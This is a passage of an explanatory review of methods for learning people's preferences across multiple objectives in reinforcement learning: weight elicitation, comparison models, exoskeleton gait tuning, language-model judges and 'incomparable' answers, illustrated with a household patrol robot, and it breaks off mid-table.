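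This work is purely theoretical, and no one was asked the questions it proposes. Real owners might struggle to answer them, because the search quickly narrows in on the point where the options are equally good, and Bıyık and colleagues expect the most mistakes there. The questions also assume that an owner values a mixture of nights at the average value of those nights, which isn't true of the light sleeper in the earlier example.

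Shao and colleagues also address the practical problem that a person can't judge a policy from one clip. A policy that randomly produces either a good or a bad trajectory may look better or worse than one that is always mediocre, depending on which clip the person sees. They therefore show how to represent any policy by at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a probability. In their example, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

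### Preferences that no weights describe

An owner who wants a gait that no set of weights selects needs a method that doesn't assume a weighted sum. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every possible return vector and the uncertainty of each estimate. The model assumes that similar outcomes have similar utilities, so an answer about one gait also changes the estimates for similar gaits. It can represent almost any smooth utility function.

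Such a flexible model starts with very little information about the user's preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore begin by assuming equal weights on all objectives, and drop this assumption after five questions because it hindered learning when they kept it longer. They also add artificial answers in which every option the user has seen beats one with the worst possible value on every objective and loses to one with the best. These answers build in the assumption that more of each objective is better. The system then shows the option with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, choosing only from achievable policies so that users don't come to expect something it can't do.

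The team compared several types of question. In pairwise comparison, the user compares each new option with the winner of the last round. In ranking, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list of everything seen so far. In clustering, the user picks a best option and sorts the rest into groups. In tests with simulated users whose utility functions the team had written, ranking generally did best and pairwise comparison did worst, especially when the answers were noisy. Pairwise comparison provides little information about how the losing options compare with one another.

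The advantage mostly disappeared when people answered the questions. Fifty crowd workers chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation, with one minute for each form of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions in that time but only 8 to 10 of the others, and all the forms led to similarly good jobs. Most workers preferred ranking, even though more of them felt the algorithm understood them when it asked pairwise questions. They liked clustering least, which surprised the team.

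The team also tried the method with two traffic experts at the city of Amsterdam, who had to choose traffic signal settings for one of the city's busiest areas. A simulator had tested 256 settings on 11 objectives, which measured delays and queues in different directions and for different road users. For 75 of these settings, no other setting was better on every objective. Each expert searched the 75 twice, once by pairwise comparison and once by ranking, and stopped when satisfied. The experts needed 22 and 20 questions with pairwise comparison, and 8 and 12 with ranking.

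Both experts preferred ranking and found the method useful. They ended up with the same setting when they ranked, but with different settings when they compared pairs, so at least one of them settled on different favourites depending on the form of the question. One search may have stopped too early, or the expert may have been partly forming a preference while answering. With only two people and no independent measure of what they wanted, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

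### Gaits judged by feel

In all these studies, people judged descriptions or watched a robot from outside. The wearer of a walking exoskeleton feels each gait, and comfort is hard to put into numbers. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used Atalante, a device with 12 motorised joints that moves the legs of people who have lost the use of them. Engineers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the wearer's energy use, but this makes little sense for Atalante because the wearer doesn't have to make an effort to walk. No other measure is known to track comfort.

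The wearer therefore tries a gait and reports whether it felt better than the last one, worse, or no different. Wearers can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and the algorithm treats the suggested gait as preferred to the one they just tried. Like Zintgraf and colleagues, the team fits a Gaussian process to the answers. The model learns a utility for gait settings rather than weights on objectives, so nobody has to define comfort first.

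To choose the next gait, the algorithm draws a utility function at random from those that fit the answers so far, and uses the gait that function rates highest. The wearer therefore mostly tries gaits they will probably like. A method that tried only to learn as much as possible might keep putting people through uncomfortable gaits. In a trial with three people that varied only step length, the algorithm settled on similar but distinct step lengths for them after 20 gaits each.

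The original method has to keep an estimate for every combination of settings, which means a million estimates for six settings with ten values each. In a follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) avoided this by drawing a random line through the best gait so far and considering only gaits on that line and gaits already tried. In simulations with six settings, the new method found good gaits in about 20 trials if the simulated wearers also suggested changes.

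Six able-bodied people then used the method to adjust the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. The researchers afterwards looked for a physical measure that would explain the choices. Most wearers' preferences fitted a measure of dynamic stability (balance in motion), but one person's fitted static stability better. The wearers had not named either property, but their comparisons let the researchers identify objectives that an engineer could write down. The sample is tiny, though, and people who can walk unaided may want something different from the patients for whom Wandercraft developed the device.

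*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used only 12 comparisons per person. Wearers walked on a treadmill with a hip exoskeleton called eWalk and chose between patterns of assistance. After a rest, they compared the pattern they had arrived at with altered versions of it. This was a useful check on whether their preferences lasted.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

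Comparisons can also settle a disagreement between demonstrators. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first infers a separate reward function from each set of demonstrations. It then treats these rewards as the objectives and learns their weights from comparisons while the agent trains. In each round, the agent trains using the average of the weights that still seem plausible, someone compares two of its trajectories, and a Bayesian update like the one above revises the weights. The method also rescales the learned rewards, whose sizes are arbitrary, so that a single comparison doesn't rule out too many possible weights.

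In the first test, an agent moved around a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. It was given a reward for time spent at the extinguisher and used 50 demonstrations to learn a reward for rescuing people. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learned one reward model from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The standard method was given 1,000 comparisons to make up for having neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward, so the numbers of questions aren't directly comparable.

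The second test used a larger grid where an agent delivers parcels, helps people, cleans tiles and should avoid breaking vases. The results depended heavily on how the team chose its questions. With random selection, 50 questions gave slightly worse results than 25. With volume removal, results kept improving as questions were added, and they were still slightly better than with random selection even if 30% of the answers were random.

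Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent by always preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both sets of demonstrations avoided vases and no positive weights on the two learned rewards could favour breaking them. This is reassuring if the demonstrators were right, but it also means that an owner can't use comparisons to correct a fault they all share.

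Every answer in these experiments came from a script, as did the demonstrations.

### Reading weights from an instruction

The owner could also tell the robot to be quiet because a child is asleep, and a language model can then translate the request into weights. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested this against demonstrations and comparisons, using a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. The robot's five objectives are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. Its policy accepts any weights on these objectives as input, so only the weights have to be inferred.

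The method finds the weights that would make the policy most likely to act as the person did in a demonstration. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also let people compare groups of runs, with each group generated from similar weights. To infer weights from instructions, they gave ChatGPT a description of the task and the objectives and asked it for five numbers.

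They collected demonstrations and answers from people who had been given one of five scenarios, such as being late for a meeting. They then measured how closely the inferred weights matched weights that experts had set for the same scenarios, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. Finally, other trials showed people a scenario with two runs, one generated for it and one for a different scenario, and recorded how often they picked the right one:

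| What the person provided | Similarity to the experts' weights | Right run picked |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 choices between single runs | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 choices between groups of two runs | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 choices between groups of five runs | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One instruction, with ChatGPT reasoning step by step | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Comparing groups of runs helped because luck affects a single run, a problem Shao and colleagues also describe. Ordinary comparisons needed 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.897. But all three kinds of comparison in the table required people to watch 100 runs, so using groups reduced the number of answers needed but not the viewing time.

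The similarity scores make the methods look more accurate than they are. If the experts gave one objective a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, as they did in three of the six examples they wrote for ChatGPT, equal weights on everything would score 0.71, the same as the demonstration. The last column is more informative. Guessing would score 50% there, and even the best method was right only about two times in three. A single sentence did better than a demonstration or 50 ordinary comparisons. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so a current one might do better.

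A better language model can't make up for a missing objective. In one of the experts' examples, the owner asks the robot to fetch an apple silently while a child sleeps, and the sample answer gives safety a weight of 0.6. The safety score covers obstacles and places where the robot might get stuck, but not noise, so the answer uses safety as the closest available substitute for quiet.

An instruction also conveys only what the owner thinks to say, and the language model fills in the rest from what people usually mean. This works well when the owner's wishes are ordinary. If an owner who minds thuds but not motor noise doesn't mention it, the model cannot infer it.

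*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models themselves. Developers often train these models on several reward models at once, for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and users may have to supply the weights. Liu and colleagues train a small network, called an adapter, to predict suitable weights from the user's request. A technical question might get a high weight on accuracy, while a request for a story might get a high weight on creativity. They report better results than existing methods in summarisation, question answering and mathematical reasoning.

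Nobody gave weights for the adapter to learn from. Liu and colleagues took existing data in which people had chosen between two responses, and scored each chosen response with all the reward models. They turned the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = e^(rᵢ/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ) + …)

Here rᵢ is the chosen response's score on objective i, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. This assumes that people chose the response because it struck the right balance between objectives, so its high scores indicate which objectives mattered to them.

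That assumption can fail badly. Suppose two responses both score 5 for honesty, one scores 2 for helpfulness and the other 1, and the person picks the more helpful one. Only helpfulness could have decided the choice, but with τ at 1 the formula gives honesty a weight of 0.95 because it doesn't use the rejected response's scores. The Bradley–Terry model would use the difference between the two responses' scores and raise the weight on helpfulness. The adapter may still produce useful defaults, since requests that call for honesty probably tend to get honest answers. But two people who type the same request get the same weights, so the adapter can't learn how one decision maker differs from another.

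### How people actually compare

All the methods that learn from comparisons assume a formula for how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method. If the formula is wrong, more answers can make the engineer more certain of the wrong weights.

One disputed assumption is that people compare the total reward in each clip. In 2022 Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. Suppose the patrol robot loses a point for every step and gains 10 when it reaches its charger. In one clip it starts far away and takes five steps straight towards the charger, for a total of −5. In another it starts next to the charger, wanders for four steps and then docks, for a total of 5.

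Many people would say that the first clip shows better behaviour. Under the summed-reward formula, people should give that answer only about once in 22,000 times, so the engineer would conclude that docking is worth much less than 10 points. The regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen, because the first robot wasted no points and the second wasted four. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did.

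The two formulas agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, because regret is then the best possible total minus the actual one. An engineer can therefore avoid much of the problem by showing the owner complete patrols from the same starting point. The problem matters more for short clips from different moments, which are common because they are quicker to judge. Regret is also harder to compute, because it requires knowing the best possible behaviour under every reward function the engineer considers.

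Another response is to change how people answer. In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found that they could bring people's choices closer to a chosen formula by training the respondents, rewording the question or displaying the quantities the formula uses. This makes the answers easier to interpret. The risk for tacit preferences is that an owner who has learned to add up displayed scores may stop paying attention to anything the scores leave out.

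The results also depend on the assumed distribution of errors. Tucker and colleagues first used a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. In the follow-up, they got better results with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, which makes large errors more likely. Neither accounts for a consistent bias, such as an owner always picking the clip on the left.

### Scripts in place of people

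Peschl and colleagues used a script to answer the comparisons, so the preference was explicit from the start. In the rescue task, the script selected the trajectory that saved more people and broke ties by time spent at the extinguisher. In the delivery task, it selected the trajectory that came closer to a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned. This rule ignores totals, so it ranks one of each equal to ten of each, which a real owner would not accept.

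*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes a method in which the user repeatedly picks a favourite from the policies found so far, and the search continues only among policies that improve on it. All the picks were simulated with an artificial utility function. When this function strongly favoured one objective, the method tended to reach a good policy faster than a non-interactive method, but it sometimes got stuck.

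Scripts let researchers measure how far the inferred weights are from the true ones, because a script's preference is known exactly and a person's is not. Researchers can also run thousands of trials and add as much noise as they like. A method that fails with a perfectly consistent script is unlikely to succeed with a less consistent person. But success with a script shows only that the method can recover a preference somebody had already written down, not that people have stable weights on these objectives at all. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is unlikely to be as consistent as their scripted feedback.

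Using people doesn't necessarily solve this. Zintgraf and colleagues wrote a utility function for their crowd workers, described it in plain words and asked them to answer accordingly. The participants in *Promptable Behaviors* acted out scenarios. Both experiments show that people can convey a preference that someone has explained to them. Bıyık and colleagues asked people about their own preferences, but first had them rank the features of the task in plain language, to encourage consistency. This probably made the answers fit a weighted sum better.

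The Amsterdam experts and the exoskeleton wearers are most like the owner of a patrol robot, because they had their own preferences, which nobody had written down for them. Researchers can't check the weights or utilities inferred for such people directly, but they can check whether the person likes the result. Bıyık and colleagues showed people the behaviour each method produced for them, and Tucker and colleagues had the three wearers in their first trial rank gaits without knowing which was which. An engineer could do the same with the patrol robot by running the chosen gait and a slightly different one on alternate nights and asking the owner each morning which was better.

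## Learning the objectives themselves from judgments

An engineer who already has a score for each objective only needs to find the weights. But nobody has a score for moving naturally, and no weighting of speed and quietness can replace one. The engineer has to learn that score from the owner's judgments of the robot's walks.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made this approach popular in 2017. In one task, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but awkward to describe in a formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do it from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

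The answers served as training data for a reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives its predicted total reward, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the totals of two clips into the chance that a person prefers each one.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the answer the person gave. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen clip one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize predicted reward. The person then judges new clips from the improving policy, and these answers help correct the reward model's errors.

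The reward model's single number doesn't record why the person chose a clip. Suppose the owner of the patrol robot picks the creeping gait over the brisk one. The creeping gait is quieter, but also slower, lower to the ground and less jerky. The reward model may learn to reward all four traits, even if the owner cared only about noise. If the owner later wants a faster walk that is just as quiet, the engineer has no separate score for speed to increase.

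A single score also represents conflicting answers poorly. Suppose the owner prefers the brisk gait by day and the creeping gait by night, but the questions don't mention the time. If half the answers favour each gait, the loss is lowest when both gaits have the same total score, just as it would be if the owner had no preference.

### Comparisons under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the objectives separate by attaching weights to every question. The teacher (the person or program that answers) might be asked which clip is better if speed counts for 0.8 and quietness for 0.2. The reward model returns one number per objective, so each clip's total is a vector, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the weighted sums. This reverses the method for inferring weights from comparisons, because the engineer sets the weights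 and infers the returns. The loss is still −log P for the chosen clip.

Varying the weights makes it possible to learn a separate score for each objective. Suppose the brisk gait should score 10 for speed and 2 for quietness, and the creeping gait the reverse. With weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on quietness, the brisk gait leads by 4.8 points. With the weights swapped, it trails by 4.8. A vector with one score per objective can fit both judgments, but a single score per gait can't, because the preferred gait changes with the weights.

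In each round of feedback, the system draws 300 pairs of clips from its stored experience and asks about every pair under 10 weightings. It then updates the reward model and recalculates all the stored rewards so that the policy doesn't train on outdated ones. The envelope Q-learning algorithm trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

Mu and colleagues tested this on five tasks. Three were small benchmarks: Deep Sea Treasure; a tree whose branches lead to fruits with different amounts of six nutrients; and a grid where an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. The other two were managing a simulated energy store and driving on a simulated three-lane highway. The only baseline was an "oracle" that used envelope Q-learning with the true rewards.

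The new method came close to the oracle's expected utility (the average value of the results under random weights) on the benchmarks and beat it on the energy and highway tasks. Its weakest result was the range of outcomes it found in the gold-and-gem task, where rewards are rare.

The method's win over the oracle is surprising because a script computed every answer from the true rewards, so the answers couldn't contain more information than the oracle had. Mu and colleagues suggest that on the highway the oracle first prioritised speed and then had to recover from the collisions this caused, while comparisons emphasise the relative merits of different ways of driving. If so, the learned rewards were easier to train on but didn't represent anyone's preferences more accurately.

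These questions would be much harder for a person to answer than for the script. One round requires 3,000 answers, which would take more than eight hours at ten seconds each. The weights are also harder to interpret than usual, because nobody has defined the scales of speed and quietness yet. An owner who couldn't state weights at the start now has to imagine having precise ones and judge by them.

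Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) similarly object, in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, that the expert has to be able to quantify each objective before combining them. They concede, however, that stated weights provide exactly the information that plain comparisons can't. Mu and colleagues accept that their assumptions, including a teacher who answers consistently under any weights, may not hold in practice. They propose choosing questions more carefully and finding ways to handle inconsistent answers.

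The questions become much more natural if one objective gets all the weight, because the owner then only has to say which walk is quieter or which is faster. Mu and colleagues prove that such answers are enough to identify the whole Pareto front, including the dips that weighted sums can't select. However, the proof covers sorting existing policies. Their training algorithm still maximises a weighted sum, so it would miss the policies in the dips.

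### A reward model for each teacher

Answers can also conflict because the people giving them want different things. One member of a household may want a fast robot, and another a robot that saves its battery. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each teacher, so each objective is whatever that teacher cares about overall.

The agent first explores without feedback, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already seen, which provides varied clips to judge. Each teacher then compares 50-step clips, and that teacher's reward model trains only on those answers, using the same kind of loss as Mu and colleagues. Six policies train together on different weightings of the teachers' rewards. They share their experience, and the system recalculates the rewards whenever the reward models are updated. The teachers keep comparing clips as the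 policies improve, and at the end each person can pick the policy that suits them best.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" and a robot arm that closes a drawer. In the main experiments, two scripted teachers answered the questions. For the cheetah, one teacher's weights were 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for saving energy, and the other's were the reverse.

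LEMUR came closest to an oracle trained on the teachers' true rewards. Two simpler methods made almost no progress. One trained a single reward model on everyone's answers, and the other trained one policy on the average of the separate reward models.

These two methods probably failed for other reasons besides combining the teachers' preferences. Averaging the two cheetah teachers gives equal weight to speed and energy, which is a sensible reward. Each of the simpler methods trained only one policy, while LEMUR trained six, and each teacher's result came from whichever of the six served that teacher best. On the cheetah task, removing the policies' shared experience also hurt LEMUR more than removing any other component the team tested.

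The comparison with Mu and colleagues' method is fairer because Adikari and colleagues gave it six policies too. It pooled the teachers' answers in one reward model. The table compares the two by hypervolume (higher is better) and by how well the learned rewards ranked individual states (1 is a perfect match with the true rewards):

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, pooled | Rank correlation, LEMUR | Rank correlation, pooled |
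|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Drawer | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

LEMUR was clearly better on the hopper. The two methods were about equal on the cheetah and on the lander, where the hypervolumes were 11,000 and 10,900. Hypervolume on the drawer task varied so much between runs that the difference means little. On the cheetah, however, LEMUR found a better compromise, scoring 4,886 against 3,313 on a measure that gives more weight to the less satisfied teacher.

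LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers per teacher on the cheetah, but 260 were enough to train adequate policies. It still worked reasonably well when the team reversed up to 15% of the answers. Choosing the questions the reward model was least certain about helped only a little. Longer clips helped more, which suggests that an engineer with a limited number of questions should first make sure each clip shows enough of the walk.

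In a small test with real people, two team members acted as the teachers for the cheetah. One favoured fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. Each gave 200 answers in under half an hour. A policy trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch. LEMUR produced a policy that Adikari and colleagues describe as balanced between the two. The test shows that a few hundred human answers can work. It doesn't show how well the method would serve an ordinary owner, because the teachers knew the method and each had a written instruction to follow.

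Like Mu and colleagues, Adikari and colleagues attach weights to the questions. They vary these weights slightly around each scripted teacher's own and give them to the system, which seems to defeat the purpose of learning from preferences. They reply that the weights only make learning more efficient. To support this, they replaced each teacher's reward model with ordinary networks that return a single score and use no weights. LEMUR still learned policies that improved for both teachers, though the results were somewhat worse and varied more. This reply is convincing, but a single score per teacher again hides why that teacher chose a clip.

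### Language models as judges

Thousands of answers are a lot to ask of a person, so some researchers use language models to judge instead. Chen and colleagues, who compared their method with an expert's hand-designed reward for the Go2 robot, had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of the robot's walks using recorded states. The model chose the better walk on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, with a separate prompt for each. The researchers repeated each question several times and took the majority answer.

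The reward model is a single network with three outputs, one for each objective, and each output trains on its own comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. A weighted sum of the outputs gives a score σ for each state, and the robot's reward is the change in that score:

r_t = σ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1})

A robot that is already walking well earns about zero for continuing, and loses points if it starts to wobble. Without discounting, the changes in score would cancel out over a walk, leaving only the difference between the last state's score and the first's. With discounting, long walks from the same starting point rank in the same order as their discounted scores. Chen and colleagues update the reward model 100 times less often than the policy, which reduces calls to the language model.

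Chen and colleagues trained the simulated robot on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, using 500 pairs of walks for each reward model. The final policies followed commanded velocities as well as policies trained on the expert's reward, and better on some terrains. Policies trained on a reward that the language model wrote as code followed them less well. LAPP, an earlier method that asks the language model for one overall judgment, didn't produce a useful policy. But LAPP normally adds its learned reward to a hand-designed one, which Chen and colleagues removed to make the comparison fair, so the failure shows only that its overall judgments weren't enough by themselves.

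All three objectives were necessary. With the velocity score alone, the robot barely learned to walk, and adding stability didn't help. The full combination did nearly twice as well as the best pair. Results on every terrain were much worse without using changes in the score as the reward. However, using changes as the reward with LAPP or the code-based reward often made training stall or become unstable.

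Chen and colleagues also checked how often the language model's judgments of 100 pairs agreed with the expert's reward:

| How they asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall judgment | 63% | | | |
| LAPP's prompt, one overall judgment | 68% | | | |
| One prompt, three judgments | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, asked several times | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

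The overall judgments are not directly comparable with the separate ones, because the team checked the overall judgments against the expert's full reward and the separate ones against parts of it. The full reward combines several considerations, so it may be harder to match. The last two rows are comparable, and they suggest a separate prompt for each objective helps with velocity. Repeating each query probably helped less, since policies trained with one query per judgment ended up nearly as good.

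The prompts already described what to prefer, so the language model didn't have to discover a tacit preference. The velocity prompt is an instruction to compare the actual velocity with the commanded one at each step and to penalise larger gaps more, which is close to the expert's formula in words. The stability prompt specifies a constant body height with little rolling or pitching. The method is useful because it saves an engineer from turning these descriptions into equations, but nobody in the study judged whether the resulting walk looked natural or pleasant.

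The method still depends on the final weights, which Chen and colleagues set by hand. They find that rough values are good enough, and say that an algorithm could instead choose the weights by maximising the policy's expected reward. But this would still require some measure of overall success, which the weights are supposed to provide. It is also hard to tell from the weights how much each objective matters, because scores in a Bradley–Terry reward model tend to be further apart on objectives that the teacher, here a language model, judges more consistently. The language model judged smoothness most accurately, so the low weight on smoothness may partly compensate for more widely spread scores.

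Overall judgments can work if the prompt states the trade-off. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4.1-nano to compare short stretches of traffic at a simulated junction. They prompted it to favour lower emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. It had to assess each stretch on both objectives before giving a single preference. They then used these preferences to train a reward model that outputs a single score.

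The resulting traffic-light policy did better than policies trained only on flow or only on emissions. It let through about as many vehicles as a policy trained on the best of nine hand-tested weightings, but carbon dioxide emissions were slightly higher, at about 65 grams per second compared with 60. Each run used about 20,000 judgments, which cost 10 to 20 US cents.

Zhao and colleagues could also change the trade-off by rewording the prompt. When they asked for balance, traffic divided almost equally between the two directions. The north–south share rose to 58% when they asked for priority for that direction because of buses, and to 77% when they asked for high north–south flow because of possible emergency vehicles. They could thus set the trade-off with words instead of weights, but each new wording required a new training run.

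### Allowing "incomparable" as an answer

The language model in the traffic study answered an average of 44% of questions with "not sure or no difference", and Zhao and colleagues discarded these answers. Christiano and colleagues had also discarded pairs that people called incomparable. Drago and colleagues argue that such answers can be informative. If one walk is faster and the other quieter, an owner who declines to choose has revealed a conflict between objectives. They cite experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when allowed to put it off.

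Their method offers four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Suppose the first walk leads by a on one objective and by b on the other, with negative numbers if it is behind. Each answer gets a score:

- First better: (a + b) / 2
- Second better: −(a + b) / 2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ|a − b| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. α and β reflect how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and γ reflects how sensitive they are to conflict. Drago and colleagues call this the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. With more objectives, the score for "incomparable" depends on the standard deviation of the leads. With one objective and without the two additional answers, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

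Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 1. If the first walk is 2 points faster and 2 points louder, a is 2 and b is −2. The scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, which add up to 20.57, so the chance of "incomparable" is 16.92 / 20.57, or 82%. If the first walk is 2 points better on both objectives, the scores are 2, −2, 0.5 and 0, and the chance of "first better" is 73%.

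| Lead on speed | Lead on quietness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 31% | 1% | 7% | 62% |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The first walk is better on both objectives, yet the most likely answer is "incomparable", because the formula depends on how much the leads differ and not on whether they have the same sign. Drago and colleagues prove that this can't happen with two objectives if γ is below about 0.71. Lowering γ to 0.6 raises the chance of "first better" in the last row to 53%, but it also lowers the chance of "incomparable" in the top row to 60%. With four or more objectives, no value of γ both avoids this flaw and meets their basic requirements for the formula.

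### Why training can get stuck

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between the two totals. Between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line joining them, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. The loss for "incomparable" isn't convex. It is 0.20 when the first walk is 2 points faster and 2 points louder, and also 0.20 when it is 2 points slower and 2 points quieter. Halfway between these cases, where the walks are equal, the loss is 1.54, which is above the line joining them.

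The loss is low in two separate regions because "incomparable" shows that the objectives conflict but not which walk is ahead on which objective. Either region fits a single answer. But the choices made across many answers have to be consistent with one another, and training can settle on a poorly matched combination.

Another formula wouldn't solve this. Drago and colleagues prove that no formula has a convex loss for all four answers if it meets just three requirements: "equal" is the most likely answer when two walks are equal, a walk far ahead on everything usually wins, and "incomparable" is the most likely answer when each walk is far ahead on something.

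If training finds the best fit, their bound on the error in the predicted answers halves when the amount of data quadruples. If training gets stuck at a worse fit, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they avoid getting stuck by splitting the problem into many convex ones, solving each and keeping the best result. They have no efficient way to do this for three objectives.

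### What the answers can't identify

Unlimited data would let an engineer recover the sum of the objectives, because the sum determines how likely "first better" and "second better" are, but not the size of the conflict between them. For example, leads of 2 and −2 with γ at 1 produce exactly the same answers as leads of 1 and −1 with γ at 2. An engineer who sets γ too high will learn objectives that are more alike than the real ones. Policies trained on them will still be Pareto optimal if there are two objectives, but they will cover only the more moderate trade-offs.

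With two objectives, the engineer also can't tell from the answers which one is speed and which is quietness. This hardly matters, because the engineer can find out by training a policy on each and watching the robot.

The ambiguity is more serious with three objectives. Suppose a walk leads by 3 on one objective and is level on the other two. Its leads add up to 3 and have a standard deviation of √2. A walk with leads of −1, 2 and 2 has the same sum and standard deviation, so the formula gives both walks the same chances for each of the four answers, even though the second walk is worse on one objective and the first is worse on none. Infinitely many sets of objectives can therefore fit the same data. Drago and colleagues can guarantee Pareto optimality only for policies trained with nearly equal weights, and approximate optimality for the rest. Their guarantees become vacuous beyond three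 objectives.

These results are mathematical, illustrated with a small grid-world example. They also assume that "incomparable" always reflects a conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer "incomparable" because a question is ambiguous or information is missing. For example, an owner might give that answer because the camera angle hides the robot's feet in one of the clips, and the formula would wrongly count it as a conflict.

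### Objectives that someone has to name

Learning a score for each objective usually requires someone to decide what the objectives are. Chen and colleagues chose theirs before they wrote any prompts, and Mu and colleagues' questions make sense only to a teacher who knows what each weight refers to. Drago and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the number of objectives and explains them to the expert. The number could in principle be inferred from the answers, but finding the smallest number that fits them is computationally intractable in general. With LEMUR, the objectives don't have to be named if each teacher stands for one of them. But with a single owner, the engineer would have to ask for judgments of speed in one session and noise in another, which requires naming both.

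Naming an objective is much easier than measuring it, but training on an owner's answers about naturalness can produce a score that no engineer could have written. The answers can also set a target level for a property, such as how soft a step should be. Asking about each property separately doesn't guarantee independent answers, though, because the owner's overall impression of a walk can still affect each one.

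An objective that nobody thinks to name is harder to deal with. If the robot's claws scratch the floor, the owner's overall choices will probably reflect that, but answers about speed, quietness and naturalness may not. The engineer can check for a missing objective by also asking for some overall comparisons and testing whether any weighting of the learned scores predicts them. If none does and the owner's choices are consistent, either an objective is missing or the owner doesn't combine the objectives as a weighted sum.

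## Describing a style by the strength of named attributes

An owner who can name a property can watch a single walk and ask for it to be softer, with smaller steps, as well as say which of two walks shows more of the property. Guan and colleagues built a method around such requests. They call the adjustable properties relative behavioural attributes, an idea adapted from computer vision, where researchers had ranked still images by named properties. The owner gives only the direction of the change. A learned reward has to supply the part that the owner can't state, such as how to keep walking naturally while the steps get shorter.

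Engineers label the clips and train the reward, which is slow but only has to be done once. Any number of owners can then adjust the same reward, and they need to label clips only if they want an attribute that the engineers left out.

### Ranking clips and aiming at a target

The main version of the method, RBA-Global, starts with recorded clips that engineers have ranked by softness and, separately, by step size. A network learns to score each state in a clip, and the clip's attribute strength is the sum of those scores. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict which clip is softer instead of which one somebody likes, so an engineer can label the clips without knowing any owner's taste.

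Every clip now has a vector of strengths, one for each attribute. A second network then learns a reward that takes a target vector as an input and gives higher totals to clips whose strengths are closer to it. Nobody has to label anything for this step, because the strengths determine the labels. Three invented clips show how:

| Clip | Softness | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
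| C | 4 | 2 |

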